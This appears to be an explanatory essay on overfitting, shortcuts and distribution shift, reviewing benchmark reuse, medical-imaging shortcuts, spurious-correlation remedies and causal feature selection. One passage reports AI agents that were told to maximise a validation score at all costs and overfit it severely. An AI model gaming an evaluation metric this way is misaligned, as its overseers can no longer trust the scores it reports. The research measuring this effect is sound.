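Data from a second environment can provide the information that cross-validation lacks. Suppose that changing fashions raise the variance of sunglasses sales in the fourth shop from 2 to 4. The covariance with drink sales rises from 1 to 1.5, because each unit of sunglasses sales still adds 0.25 to drink sales and the influence of the weather stays the same. Dividing the change in covariance by the change in variance gives 0.5/2 = 0.25, the true effect.

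In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) generalise this ratio to many inputs and use it as the target of a penalty. With no penalty, their method is least squares on the pooled data, and as the penalty grows, the coefficients move towards the target. The target equals the causal effects if the two environments differ enough in every direction, the average response of Y to its causes stays the same, and the covariance between the inputs and the unexplained part of Y does not change. When a change acts directly on Y, the target may differ from the causal effects. In one of their simulations, the true effects are 1 and 0, but the target is 0.44 and −0.92. These coefficients still give stable predictions under changes like those in the training data, even though they are not the causal effects.

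Berarducci and colleagues tested the method on the activity of ten genes in human cells, using nine to predict the tenth. The test data came from 417 genetic interventions left out of the training data. With 100 cells from each of two training environments, the penalised model had a lower error than least squares in about 77 per cent of the tests. With the full sample of 12,605 cells, least squares did better in about 75 per cent, mostly by small margins. They explain that least squares is already precise in large samples, while the penalty can add unnecessary variability. In this experiment, the penalty seems to have helped more with sampling error than with the change of environment.

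Researchers can also use direct interventions to set the penalty. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) does this for linear probes, which are regressions that predict a quantity from a neural network's internal activity. A probe may predict the quantity accurately from activity that the network does not use. To check whether the network uses it, one can change the activity along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes as it should.

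In a small network trained on sequences from a simple random process, they fitted the probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error. The unpenalised probe had about 40 times lower prediction error than a ridge probe, but changing the network's activity along the unpenalised probe's direction barely affected the output. The ridge probe, whose penalty they had chosen using the results of interventions, steered the output mostly as intended. When they held out some of the sequences, the unpenalised probe still predicted about ten times better, so choosing by held-out error would have selected the probe that barely affected the output.

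They also used probes to look for people's years of birth in Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. The unpenalised probe showed a lot of ordinary overfitting. Its error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on held-out data, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In this case a held-out test did expose the problem, and a penalty improved both prediction and intervention. Emneby and colleagues tested only one language model and do not claim that ridge regression always finds the directions a network uses.

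These results give people who prefer the overfitting label an argument, since regularization, the standard remedy for overfitting, can reduce confounding for the same mathematical reason that it reduces sampling error. But they cannot choose its strength in the usual way, by comparing predictive scores on data from one source, because a model can improve those scores by using the confounded association. People who prefer a causal label can use regularization without listing the hidden causes, but they have to know how much of the association is due to confounding and in which direction the confounding biases it. That knowledge has to come from an intervention, a second environment or an assumption about how the data arose.

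## What the failures of trained models and of people look like

If most failures in practice were sampling error, they would be worst where the test set is small and many people have tuned models against it, and a fresh test set from the same source would reveal them. Machine learning benchmarks are a good place to check, because researchers reuse the same test data for years. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) distinguishes overfitting a training set from overfitting a test set, which means doing better on the test set than on the source as a whole. An ordinary held-out test cannot reveal test-set overfitting, because a test set that people tune against has in effect become part of the training sample.

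### Competitions with a hidden second test

Competitions on Kaggle, a machine learning platform, are in effect an experiment on test-set overfitting. Kaggle shuffles each competition's test cases and divides them into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for all the cases without knowing which part each belongs to. They see only their public score until the end, when the private score decides the winner. If the division is random, the two parts have the same distribution, so if public scores are systematically better than private ones, the difference comes from overfitting.

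Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 competitions that Kaggle scored by plain accuracy, the two scores rose together. If participants had mostly been fitting accidents of the public part, their private scores would have stalled while their public scores kept rising. The largest of these competitions had more than 35,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues also looked separately at the top tenth of submissions, which had probably been tuned the most. In the four largest competitions, the gap between the public and private scores of these submissions was at most about one percentage point, and in one of the four the private scores were higher.

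Five competitions had clearly larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the cases at random. The other four had test sets that were very small, at least in effect. One had only 90 cases in the public part of its test set, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people.

The size of a test set matters because chance inflates the best score more on a small set. Suppose that 1,000 models are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors. The luckiest model will typically score about 12 points too high on 90 test cases, but only about 1.3 points too high on 10,000. Real models make many of the same errors, which lowers both figures. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

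In most of the largest competitions, the gaps were bigger than chance alone would produce, especially among the best submissions, which suggests some overfitting. But in a test set of 200,000 cases, a gap can be statistically significant and still too small to matter.

### Why the new ImageNet test was harder

Recht and colleagues had no hidden second half of ImageNet, so they tested models on a rebuilt test set. Accuracy dropped, but later models lost less than earlier ones, and this was their main evidence that tuning had not caused the drop. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both. Recht and colleagues admit that this does not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

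Recht and colleagues also showed that measured accuracy depends on how the test images are chosen. Crowd workers had judged whether each candidate photograph showed the object in its label, and the share who said it did is the photograph's *selection frequency*. From one pool of correctly labelled photographs, the researchers made three test sets with different selection frequencies. Compared with the old test set, average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower on one, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third. They treated the hardest set as the proper replication because its average selection frequency, 73 per cent, was closest to the 71 per cent they had measured for the original images.

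Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this matching. Steinhardt, whose post began the exchange about margarine, is a coauthor. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Photographs in the new pool were generally of lower quality than those in ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered out worse ones. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be an overestimate for a new photograph than for one from ImageNet.

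Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in 1,000. The two groups look identical on those ten flips, but the fair coins will land heads only about half the time on the next ten.

When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5 points.

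This changes the interpretation of the drop more than its size. The models lost almost 12 points on the new images, and most of this is still a shift gap, because the new images were harder. But the shift came from selecting images on noisy measurements, which is the same statistical mistake as searching for margarine charts. The sampling error arose when the test set was built, not when the models were trained. If tuning had contributed equally to every model's drop, its contribution would presumably have to fit within the remaining 3.6 points, along with the effects of any other differences between the two sets.

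### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of this practice by training 36,000 models for five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. They picked the best combination twice, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test set.

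Picking by the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by about 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller tasks, one based on simple artificial signals and the other on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs showed no gain, almost always because both methods had picked the same combination. The ranking of the models stayed the same on three of the five tasks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models with almost equal scores swapped places.

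Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it openly. But their experiment covers only one search of 30 random combinations, and they acknowledge that a search method that learns from its earlier attempts could overfit more. A comparison would also be unfair if only some researchers tuned on the test set.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested searches that do learn from earlier attempts. AI agents improved models for eight datasets over many rounds, using feedback from a validation set. Another agent then summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data. It largely succeeded, even with 32 tokens. A summary that short can carry very little information, so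 the strategy could hardly have depended on accidents of the validation set.

Their calculation for a stricter form of feedback explains why. Suppose the validation set has 5,000 cases and an agent submits up to 50 models, learning each time only whether the new model beats the best so far. About 14 million possible sequences of replies end in a seventh improvement, and each sequence leads to one model. The chance that a given model's score is misleading shrinks exponentially with the number of cases, so the possible error stays small even with 14 million candidates. With 95 per cent confidence, the score of the seventh improvement is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, compared with 2.4 points for the first model.

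Bertran and colleagues also deliberately produced severe overfitting by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result on the validation set was more than 10 per cent better than on data the agents had never seen. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short summary.

Richer feedback may also make reusing a test set less safe. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses leaderboards that score models on several criteria and let users choose the weights. Under some conditions, the test set needed for safe reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The paper supports this with simple attacks on four language-model benchmarks, though these don't show that researchers usually exploit the feedback this way.

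Overfitting to test sets is therefore large when the test set is tiny or someone deliberately exploits it, and small otherwise, much as the theory of sampling error predicts. Models can still overfit their *training* data. Every type of model that Fregonara and colleagues checked could memorise nearly all of it. But this kind of overfitting seldom explains why a model with a good test score fails later, because a held-out test catches it.

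### X-rays from three hospital systems

Medical images are a harder test, because a hospital may use a model trained on none of its own data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, including 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They trained neural networks on different groups of patients for a simulated pneumonia screening task, then tested them at other hospitals. As the title indicates, performance varied between hospitals.

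A network could pass a held-out test without using the lungs. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each supply 10,000 X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 30 per cent of the images from hospital A and 2 per cent of those from hospital B. Radiographers put a small metal marker on each image to distinguish left from right, and the two hospitals use different markers.

Suppose a network uses only the marker and rates every image from A as riskier than every image from B. A common score for such ratings is the probability that a random image with pneumonia is rated higher than a random image without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ratings score 1. The network scores 0.76. It will get about the same score on any number of held-out images from the two hospitals, because its rule does not depend on chance patterns in the sample. At a third hospital that uses one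 type of marker for everyone, the score falls to 0.5, and the whole drop is shift gap.

This example is a problem for the broad version of the overfitting view, which recommends collecting images from more hospitals. Within either hospital, the marker is the same on every image and predicts nothing. It became predictive only when the two collections were pooled. Pooling images from a hundred hospitals would not remove the cue if their pneumonia rates still differed and each had its own marker. The broad view's other recommendation, to hold out whole hospitals, works better here because the network could not use a marker that was absent from its training images. One could also select the training images so that the proportion with pneumonia is the same for every hospital. The marker would then carry no information about the disease, but someone would first have to suspect that the hospital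 matters.

In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed classifying the rules a network can learn by where they stop working. The failures described so far fit this classification, and the table applies it to the X-rays.

| What the network relies on | Training images | Held-out images, same hospitals | Images from a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents of individual images (overfitting) | Works | Fails | Fails |
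| The metal marker (a shortcut) | Works | Works | Fails |
| Signs of pneumonia in the lungs (the intended rule) | Works | Works | Works |

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts well on training data and on held-out data from the same source, but not where the intended task differs. The classification is useful because it depends on tests people can carry out, not on a theory of what went wrong. Its weakness is that a rule can move down the table only provisionally, because a network that passes at one new hospital may still be using a shortcut that happens to work there too.

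### Shortcuts with memorised exceptions

A network can also combine the failures in the first two rows of the table by following a shortcut for most images and memorising the rest. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied this case in 2020. A variation on Shalizi's biopsy example shows how it works.

Suppose the pathologists were less consistent than in the original story, so that the direction of the light matches the diagnosis in 950 of 1,000 training images. Tissue texture indicates the right diagnosis in 900 of them, and its errors are unrelated to those of the light. A large network can classify all 1,000 correctly by following the light and memorising 50 exceptions, or by following the texture and memorising 100. Assume memorising an image doesn't affect the predictions for any other image.

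| Accuracy on | Light, with 50 exceptions memorised | Texture, with 100 exceptions memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 100% | 100% |
| New images from the same source | 95% | 90% |
| New images from that source where the light is misleading | 0% | 90% |
| Images where the light is unrelated to disease | 50% | 90% |

Both labels apply to the network that follows the light. It memorises the 50 exceptions, which is overfitting in the narrow sense and accounts for the sampling gap of 5 points. It also relies on the light, a shortcut that accounts for the shift gap of 45 points. But where the light is misleading, accuracy drops from 100 per cent on the training images to zero on new ones from the same source, so those cases alone would look like the most extreme overfitting possible.

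The usual remedies for overfitting would still fail. A sample of 100,000 images would contain 5,000 exceptions, and a large enough network could memorise those too. A smaller network, or one with a strong penalty, might be unable to memorise them. Its training accuracy would then fall to 95 per cent and the sampling gap would close, but it would still get every new exception wrong. Giving the exceptions more weight in training also has no effect once the network has memorised them, because it no longer makes training errors on them that the extra weight could magnify.

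Memorisation itself does harm here in one way, by removing the training errors that could reveal the problem. If a network got 50 training images wrong, the students could look at them and might notice the lamp.

The network's reliance on the light is also hard to fault, because when the light and the texture disagree about a new image from this source, the odds are 19 to 9 that the light indicates the correct answer. A perfect learner with unlimited data from the source would also favor the light, so this preference is not itself a result of overfitting.

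### People with 27 observations

People who learn from data make errors that resemble some of these. Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, showed 230 students the records of 11 imaginary machines. Each record listed 27 trials, showing whether a red light and a blue light were on and whether a sound occurred. The students could take notes, and later had only these notes to help them predict the sound from the lights. One randomly chosen prediction earned them $25 if it was right. Nobody told them how the machines worked or which patterns were possible.

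On average, the students' predictions were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing and 83 per cent for the best possible rule. Fréchette and colleagues then worked out which rule best explained each student's predictions for each machine. Excluding one machine where the lights were irrelevant, the students used the right rule in 61 per cent of cases. In 26 per cent they made what Fréchette and colleagues call a *non-conditioning error*, ignoring the lights. In the other 13 per cent they made a *misalignment error*, using the lights in the wrong way, for example by relying on one that didn't matter.

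The effect of a misleading correlation is clearest in four of the machines. In all four, the best rule is to predict the sound when the red light is on and ignore the blue light. In two, the blue light is unrelated to everything else. In the other two, it tends to match the red light, so it correlates with the sound but adds no information for someone who can see the red light. "Low noise" means that linked variables match 90 per cent of the time, and "high noise" means 80 per cent.

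| Machine | Right rule | Ignored the lights | Used the blue light | Accuracy lost by ignoring the lights | Accuracy lost by using the blue light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue unrelated, low noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 30 points | 18 points |
| Blue unrelated, high noise | 57% | 30% | 13% | 21 points | 17 points |
| Blue matches red, low noise | 59% | 17% | 24% | 31 points | 9 points |
| Blue matches red, high noise | 46% | 22% | 32% | 21 points | 10 points |

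Use of the blue light rises from an average of 12 per cent to 28 per cent when the light correlates with the sound. Fréchette and colleagues describe this as an effect of confounding. Strictly speaking, the blue light in these machines is an indirect cause of the sound rather than confounded with it, because it influences the red light, which influences the sound. The difference doesn't matter for prediction, since in both cases the blue light doesn't help once the red one is known.

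Narrow overfitting does not explain the increase. The correlation between the blue light and the sound was a real feature of the machine and would have continued in further trials. Fréchette and colleagues also chose the 27 trials to match the machine's true probabilities as closely as possible, so there were few chance patterns to fit. Every student saw the same trials, so chance patterns cannot explain why some students used the blue light and others did not. Because the trials contained so few chance patterns, the experiment also cannot show how often people see patterns in ordinary small samples, where chance patterns are common.

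The causal label doesn't fit well either. Fréchette and colleagues state that causality plays no role in the task, since the students never had to predict what would happen if someone switched a light on. Their mistake is probably best described as a wrong model form. These students saw both relevant variables but combined them wrongly, most often by predicting the sound when either light was on or only when both were.

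Their error lowered accuracy by only 9 or 10 points while the two lights usually matched. Students who used an irrelevant blue light on the other machines lost 17 or 18 points. Someone who learned to use the blue light on a machine where it matched the red one would therefore probably do worse if the lights stopped matching. The experiment did not test this, because the machines never changed.

Non-conditioning errors are almost the opposite of overfitting. Students made them about 10 percentage points more often, on average, when the data were noisier, whereas someone prone to overfitting would be expected to find more false patterns in noise. In effect, the students' model left out a variable that was on the screen. Fréchette and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory, in which experienced Indonesian seaweed farmers lost output because they had not noticed that pod size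 mattered.

The sound occurred in about 62 per cent of trials, so the best rule that ignores the lights, always predicting the sound, would have been right that often. Most of these students instead mixed their predictions, apparently at random. Someone who predicts the sound at random in 60 per cent of trials is right only about 52 per cent of the time.

Some students understood the machines very well. Fréchette and colleagues asked 70 of them to make further predictions with the red light hidden. Those who had used the right rule on all four machines in the table predicted the sound 85 percentage points more often when the blue light was on than when it was off, if blue matched red on that machine, but only 4 points more often if the two lights were unrelated. They had ignored the blue light while they could see the red one, and used it as a substitute when they could not. A shopkeeper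 should likewise use sunglasses sales only when there is no thermometer to read.

How the students took notes may explain the difference. On the four machines, those who recorded how often each combination of lights and sound occurred used the right rule 88 per cent of the time. Only 6 per cent of them wrongly used the blue light, compared with 32 per cent of those who described the correlations in words. A note that both lights go with the sound is true, but it omits whether the blue light still matters once the red one is known. However, the students chose how to take notes, and those who counted combinations may have been better at the task anyway. Testing whether counting helps would require assigning the note-taking method at random.

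## Which remedies work when they are compared

Researchers often test these remedies on Waterbirds, a set of images that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In 95 per cent of the 4,795 training images the background matches the bird, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A network trained in the usual way is right 98 per cent of the time on new images with the same proportions, but only 75 per cent of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The second figure is its *worst-group accuracy*. Accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below this figure.

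*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) compares several remedies on datasets including Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1 per cent of the training photographs show blond men. The MultiNLI task is to judge how two sentences are related, and words such as "no" and "never" often appear in pairs that contradict each other. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

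| Method | Cases whose group must be known | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| Balanced subset: train on equal numbers from each group | All training and tuning cases | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO: give more weight to groups with high losses | All training and tuning cases | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Just Train Twice: find likely exceptions with a first model, then give them more weight | Tuning cases | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
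| Last-layer retraining: refit the final weights on balanced data | Tuning cases | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

The balanced subset is a good argument against collecting more data from the same source. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so a balanced subset has at most 224, less than 5 per cent of the training set. Discarding the rest raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. So few images were probably enough because the network was already pretrained on ImageNet. On MultiNLI the gain was only 3 points, far less than with Group DRO, which keeps all the data.

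Regularisation seems to help mainly in combination with other remedies. Sagawa and colleagues stressed regularisation when they introduced Group DRO, because reweighting does not help with images the model has memorised. Last-layer retraining also uses a penalty, which removes features that the balanced data do not support.

All four remedies require a record of the misleading attribute, such as the background, for at least some cases. People can sometimes add this information later. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which annotators label training examples with possible unmeasured variables. This turns the problem into covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes.

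The remedies also lower overall accuracy when the test data has the same mix of groups as the training data. Of 1,000 CelebA photographs in the training proportions, the ordinary network classifies about 953 correctly and the retrained one about 913. The retrained network classifies about four more of the ten blond men correctly, but about 44 fewer of the other people.

### Retraining only the last layer

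The last layer of a network predicts from a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers unchanged and refitted the last layer on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. This worked much better than refitting it on training images, which the network may have memorised.

This works because the ordinary network had already learned to recognise the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose from 74 to 94 per cent without any retraining. The accuracy of another network, trained without mismatched backgrounds, rose from 38 to 94 per cent. So both networks represented the relevant variable, the bird, but gave the background too much weight.

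Retraining the last layer fails if the earlier layers have not kept the useful feature. In one artificial test, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit always matched the label, the features did not contain enough information to classify the photographs accurately. In another test, retraining the last layer of an ImageNet model raised the share of its decisions based on shape instead of texture from 21 to 34 per cent, whereas full training on only images with altered textures produced a share of 81 per cent.

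Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) later modified the method in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, because networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Deleting the feature

In an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, removing a misleading background from the training images worked only when the test images lacked it too. A network trained on birds against plain grey had a worst-group accuracy of 95.5 per cent on test images with grey backgrounds, but 75.2 per cent on images with real ones, about the same as after ordinary training. A network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 91.9 per cent on the images with real backgrounds. The network trained on grey had probably never learned to ignore backgrounds,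 because it had never seen any.

Even complete deletion can reduce accuracy. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on work by Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang gives two familiar reasons. The remaining features may be too noisy to determine the answer, or the deletion may damage them, as when masking a person also hides the barbell that identifies the sport. Khani and Liang found a third reason, which applies even if the remaining features determine the answer exactly and the deletion leaves them intact.

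Their example has three legitimate features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and a single training case. The right answer is always 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. In the training case, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so the answer is 2 and s is 1. As in benign overfitting, the procedure picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the data exactly. Without s, it must put a weight of 2 on z₁, so the sum of squares is 4. With s, it can put a weight of 1 on each of z₁ and s, so the sum of squares is 2. It therefore uses s, although s adds no information. The resulting rule is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

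| New case (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Right answer | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The training case contains no information about z₂ or z₃. Without s, the procedure treats both as irrelevant. With s, it produces a different estimate, which happens to be right for z₂ and wrong for z₃. Deleting s therefore increases the error in a population where z₂ varies a lot and reduces it where z₃ does. With three suitably varied training cases, both models would fit the right rule, and deleting s would not affect the error. The added error comes from a shortage of data, as in narrow overfitting, even though s looks like a problem of missing variables or causal misunderstanding.

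Khani and Liang also tested deletion on CelebA by training a small network to recognise lipstick, with a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings. Removing that input lowered overall accuracy by only about 1 point from 82 per cent. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings and for those who wore neither, but rose substantially for people who wore only one. When the input was kept, deliberately giving it the wrong value lowered overall accuracy by about 17 points, so deletion gave some protection against errors in that input.

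Khani and Liang also prove that balancing is not guaranteed to work. Even when the spurious feature and the answer are independent in the training data, there are cases where the model relies on the feature and deleting it helps in one population but hurts in another. The proof does not show how often such cases occur, and balancing did well in the measured comparisons. Where deletion would hurt, they suggest using unlabelled data to train a model that matches the full model's predictions without depending on the spurious feature.

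### Training for invariance

Causal methods try to avoid needing group labels by comparing environments. The best known is *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every training environment. CORAL, which is not specifically causal, makes the features' averages and covariances similar across environments.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, each time holding out one environment for the final test. They tried the same number of settings for every method. The table shows accuracy in the held-out environment, grouped by which data they used to choose the settings.

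| Method | All seven collections, settings chosen on training environments | All seven, settings chosen on the test environment | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |

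When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using only the training environments, no specialised method beat ordinary training by a meaningful margin. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four collections, by 0.8 to 2 points. They attribute this to larger networks, careful tuning and random alterations to the training images, and in one case to more training data. This gives some support to the overfitting view, because these standard ways to improve accuracy on data from the same source also seem to have helped in new environments. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not measure how much each one contributed.

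*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that such comparisons can be unfair to specialised methods, because spurious correlations in the validation data mislead the choice of model. In Colored MNIST, a collection of coloured handwritten digits, for example, the shape of a digit gives the right label 75 per cent of the time in all three environments. Its colour gives the right label 90 and 80 per cent of the time in two environments, but only 10 per cent in the third. On held-out images from the first two, a rule that follows colour scores 85 per cent on average and one that follows shape scores 75. Choosing the rule with the higher score therefore means choosing colour, which scores 10 per cent in the third environment.

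The objection is right about Colored MNIST, where IRM gains 18 points when settings are chosen on the test environment. But it doesn't explain the results on the other six collections, where IRM is about 1.8 points behind ordinary training on average, even with settings chosen this way.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also chose settings by leaving out one training environment at a time, as the broad overfitting view implies they should. Ordinary training then averaged 63.8 per cent accuracy instead of 67.0. Most of the loss came from Colored MNIST, where setting aside the test environment leaves only two for training, so each trial model learns from just one. Without Colored MNIST, the difference shrinks to about 0.8 points. Holding out whole environments may still be a good way to detect a shift gap, but it is unreliable for choosing settings when there are so few environments.

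### Using only causal features

Another causal remedy is to decide which features cause the outcome and ignore the rest. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. The environments were, for example, different states or groups of people. They used published research and expert advice to sort each task's features by their relation to the outcome. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the outcome and are unlikely to be influenced by it. A larger set of "arguably causal" features also includes uncertain cases and those where influence may run both ways.

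In all 16 tasks, models using every available feature were at least as accurate in the new environment as models using either causal selection, allowing for statistical error. The shift gap was significantly smaller with all features in 7 tasks and with causal features in only one, predicting hospital deaths, where the model using them predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

Even features that are effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure and heart disease in diabetes prediction, improved accuracy in the new environment when added to the causal features. This happened in all five tasks that had such features. Used alone, the effects did very badly in the new environment in two of the five tasks.

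On the 8 tasks with enough training environments to run them, neither IRM nor four related causal methods improved on standard models with arguably causal features. Peters and colleagues' method, which searches for invariant relations, returned any causes in only 1 of 6 tasks.

The comparison partly reflects how much information each feature set contains. For hospital deaths, the causal set had 5 features and the full set had 7,491. The causal set for diabetes had only 4 features and left out obesity, because treating diabetes can also lead to weight gain. But leaving out possible causes cannot be the whole explanation, since the arguably causal set includes obesity, and arguably causal sets did not beat the full sets either. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and only a few, all in one task, did significantly better than the full set. That task was to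 predict whether a student answers a question correctly, and removing the skill being tested helped, even though it is almost certainly a cause.

### The causal side's reply

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks where the causal features had done worst. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between environments, while for many non-causal features that relation barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or unrecorded common causes interfered. Either problem would violate the conditions under which causal theory predicts a stable relation.

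Nastl and Hardt had already said that their results do not contradict the theory but suggest that real tabular datasets rarely meet its conditions. The reply is therefore a better defense of the theory than of the remedy, because an analyst who chooses features by consulting the research literature, as Nastl and Hardt did, has no guarantee of finding stable ones.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a shift in which the causal selection does better. In a simplified version,

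y = x + s·r + noise of variance 1,

where x and r are independent with variance 1, and s is 1 in the training data. A model with both features learns y = x + r, while a model restricted to x learns y = x. If s later changes, their squared errors are 1 + (1 − s)² and 1 + s².

| Strength of the relation with r in use (s) | Error using x and r | Error using only x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
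| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Leaving out r helps only if its relation to y falls below half its original strength. Most shifts between states or hospitals may be milder than that, which would explain why using all features did so well. The example is an odd defence of causal selection, though, because Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but their equation generates y from r, so r could equally be a cause whose effect changes. The arithmetic supports dropping unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

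In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that invariance training fails when hidden common causes change between environments, because no relation among the recorded features is then stable. State policies, for instance, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment but falls with it in the pooled data. Both ordinary training and the invariance methods learned the downward trend. Giving the model the feature's average and spread in each environment corrected the direction, and adding a feature influenced by the hidden cause improved the predictions further. Adding this information is the remedy the missing-variable view recommends, with stand-ins used because the hidden cause itself was not recorded.

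Their evidence for hidden common causes in real data is weaker. They show that the inputs, the outcomes and the relations between them all differ across environments, but these differences would also occur if states applied different eligibility rules to people with the same income.

Their accuracy figures do support the earlier benchmark results. With all features, a standard method based on decision trees was 77.0 per cent accurate in new environments, compared with 64.9 per cent for IRM. The tree method's accuracy was 76.7 per cent with the arguably causal features, but only 69.9 per cent with the strictly causal ones. An ordinary neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8 per cent) than with all features (73.3 per cent). These averages come from randomly chosen settings, which may put methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage.

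Another reply is that these benchmarks test the wrong thing, because they measure how well models predict in environments that differ naturally, not how well they predict the effects of interventions. Nastl and Hardt mention pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a problem where causal methods may be useful. In hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because doctors treated them more intensively. That correlation helps to predict deaths as long as the treatment continues, but using it to decide whom to send home would be dangerous.

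Finding causes and predicting well can also require different methods. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) adds an invariance test to a method that builds classifiers from simple rules. With ten features selected, it found more of the listed causes than the original method on four of six tables of the same kind, and the same number on one. According to the paper, using only causes lowers predictive accuracy, which makes it a tradeoff between understanding and predicting.

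Some methods for text look for spurious words by estimating whether changing a word would change the right label. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, van Rooij and Leidinger, 2025) addresses the limits of this approach. Negation in MultiNLI illustrates one difficulty. Removing "not" from a sentence often does change whether it contradicts another, so the word has a real effect. But a model that treats every "not" as a sign of contradiction is still wrong, because the effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

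### Using a few cases from the new setting

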